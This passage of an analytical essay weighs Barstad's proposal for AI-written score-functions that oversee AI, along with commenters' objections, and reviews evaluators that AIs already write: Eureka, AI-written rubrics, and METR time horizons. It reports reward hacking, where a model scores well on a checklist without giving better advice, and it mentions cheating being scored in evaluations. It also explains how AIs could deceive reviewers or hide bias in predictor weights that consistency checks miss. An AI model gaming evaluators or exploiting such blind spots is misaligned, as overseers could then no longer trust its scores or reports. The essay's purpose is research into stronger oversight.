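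johnswentworth's starting point was that people might lack the expertise to judge the steps, and might not realise it, in which case the proposal "is hosed". Barstad replied that this was too general, since it didn't specify which people or which steps. He didn't expect people to assess their own reliability correctly. He expected a score-function to do it for them, using facts about the reviewer and the step, and thought the method might work even if it separated good judgements from bad ones imperfectly. This is a reasonable reply when some people judge a step well, but not when everyone gets it wrong.

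johnswentworth also saw no built-in way to find out whether people were answering correctly. Barstad pointed to the search for contradictions, and later agreed that passing it wasn't enough.

The next objection bears most directly on the limits. Barstad had claimed that limits written by people would make a consistent score-function more likely to be trustworthy. johnswentworth asked why that would be so in worlds where people "don't really understand what they're doing". Barstad answered with his list of limits and the higher-level test. The test answers part of the question, because people don't have to choose good limits at the first attempt if AIs can show them when the limits fail. But he never directly discussed people who don't understand what they are doing, who might approve the wrong questions or reward reach on the wrong claims and wouldn't necessarily learn of the mistake from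 the test.

Barstad's best answer was probably to the question of how to check a superintelligence's claims about when people are hard to fool. People would test the score-function instead of reading it. Testing a program can be much easier than understanding why it works, though the check is only as reliable as the tests.

Barstad didn't answer johnswentworth's complaint that nothing checks whether the system is asking the right questions. He wrote that he wasn't sure which questions johnswentworth had in mind, and that he had an answer for every interpretation he could think of, but covering them all could be long-winded.

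This was a serious omission, because the complaint is close to the main point of the essay. A perfect score-function could confirm that a chip contains no back door without revealing a fault in the software, if nobody asked about the software. An honest AI that people could talk to might tell them they were worrying about the wrong thing. Here a direct answer has an advantage over an evaluator, if people have an AI they can trust to give one.

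johnswentworth's remaining complaint was that the proposal had too many pieces and needed "simplification more than clarification". Barstad conceded that he might well be right. He had already left out ideas that he considered central in order to keep his replies short.

Another commenter, aysja, argued that plans to hand alignment research to AIs seem to need systems smart enough to solve new scientific problems but not smart enough to deceive people. Barstad's scheme is meant to avoid this requirement by assuming that the writers could deceive people and trying to make deception lose points. That only helps if the points depend on everything a writer could use to deceive.

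### Bias in the parts that don't count

The length limit doesn't cover the predictors. A predictor might have billions of weights, and none of them count towards the length of the short program that calls it. An exception that would add 40 characters to the score-function adds nothing to the counted length if it is in a predictor's weights instead.

The higher-level test can also miss a bias if both score-functions call the same predictor, because the bias pushes both in the same direction and the search may find no contradiction. Running the search again with a separately built predictor could expose a bias that only one predictor has. If both predictors share the bias, people would have to test them directly, which is hardest for text that nobody should read.

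People also have to write the top-level rules, which set how long a score-function may be, which questions and parts it may use, and which claims can earn it points for reach. AIs could propose these rules too, but people would then need further rules for choosing among the proposals.

Barstad recommends that people describe a range of possible restrictions instead of a single set. The result then depends less on any one choice, and a mistaken restriction may show up because it leads to different conclusions from the rest. Using a range doesn't protect against a mistake shared by all of it. The AIs have no reason to point out such a mistake unless a rule rewards them for it, and people can't write that rule for a mistake they haven't thought of.

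### Evaluators that AIs already write

AIs have been writing simpler evaluators for several years. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write short programs that scored the movements of simulated robots. A separate network learned to make movements that scored well. The researchers measured how well each robot did its task, passed the results back to GPT-4 and had it improve the code. Across 29 simulated environments, training with GPT-4's code produced better results than using human experts' code on 83% of the tasks.

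This result counts against both disputed premises of the circularity objection. GPT-4 wrote useful evaluators for movements that another network had to learn, so it didn't need to be able to perform the movements to judge them. The researchers also didn't need to trust GPT-4's aims, because they could see whether a robot had done its task. But that second point depends on having a simulator and a human-written measure of success, so it applies only to tasks that can be tested this way.

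Developers also use AI-written rubrics, which are checklists for marking an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang, Lau and colleagues had language models write a separate checklist for each training question, and a judge model marked answers against it. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the best version scored up to about 30% higher in relative terms than training on a judge's direct ratings (for example, 0.39 instead of 0.30).

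An AI-written evaluator can therefore be better than asking an AI how good an answer is. The result is a weaker example of recursive oversight, though, because the models that wrote the checklists had reference answers. HealthBench also marks answers against checklists, written by doctors, so a model trained on checklists may have an advantage.

A checklist can still reward the wrong thing, since a model under training might cover every item without giving sensible advice. Its score would then rise without its answers improving, as happened when OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking on a weaker model's ratings. Breaking a rating into separate items makes some faults easier to notice, but it also gives the model more specific targets.

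Barstad's search for contradictions would be easy to try on rubrics. For a medical question, one model could try to write the highest-scoring answer that recommends a treatment, while another tries to write the highest-scoring answer that advises against it. If both get full marks, the rubric isn't measuring whether the advice is right. Trainers could run this test on thousands of questions without knowing the correct advice for any of them.

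Even a good evaluator leaves people to decide what counts as success. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimates how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to 50%, and calls this the model's time horizon. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scores cheating. METR could apply either scoring rule consistently, so it can't choose between them by checking for consistency.
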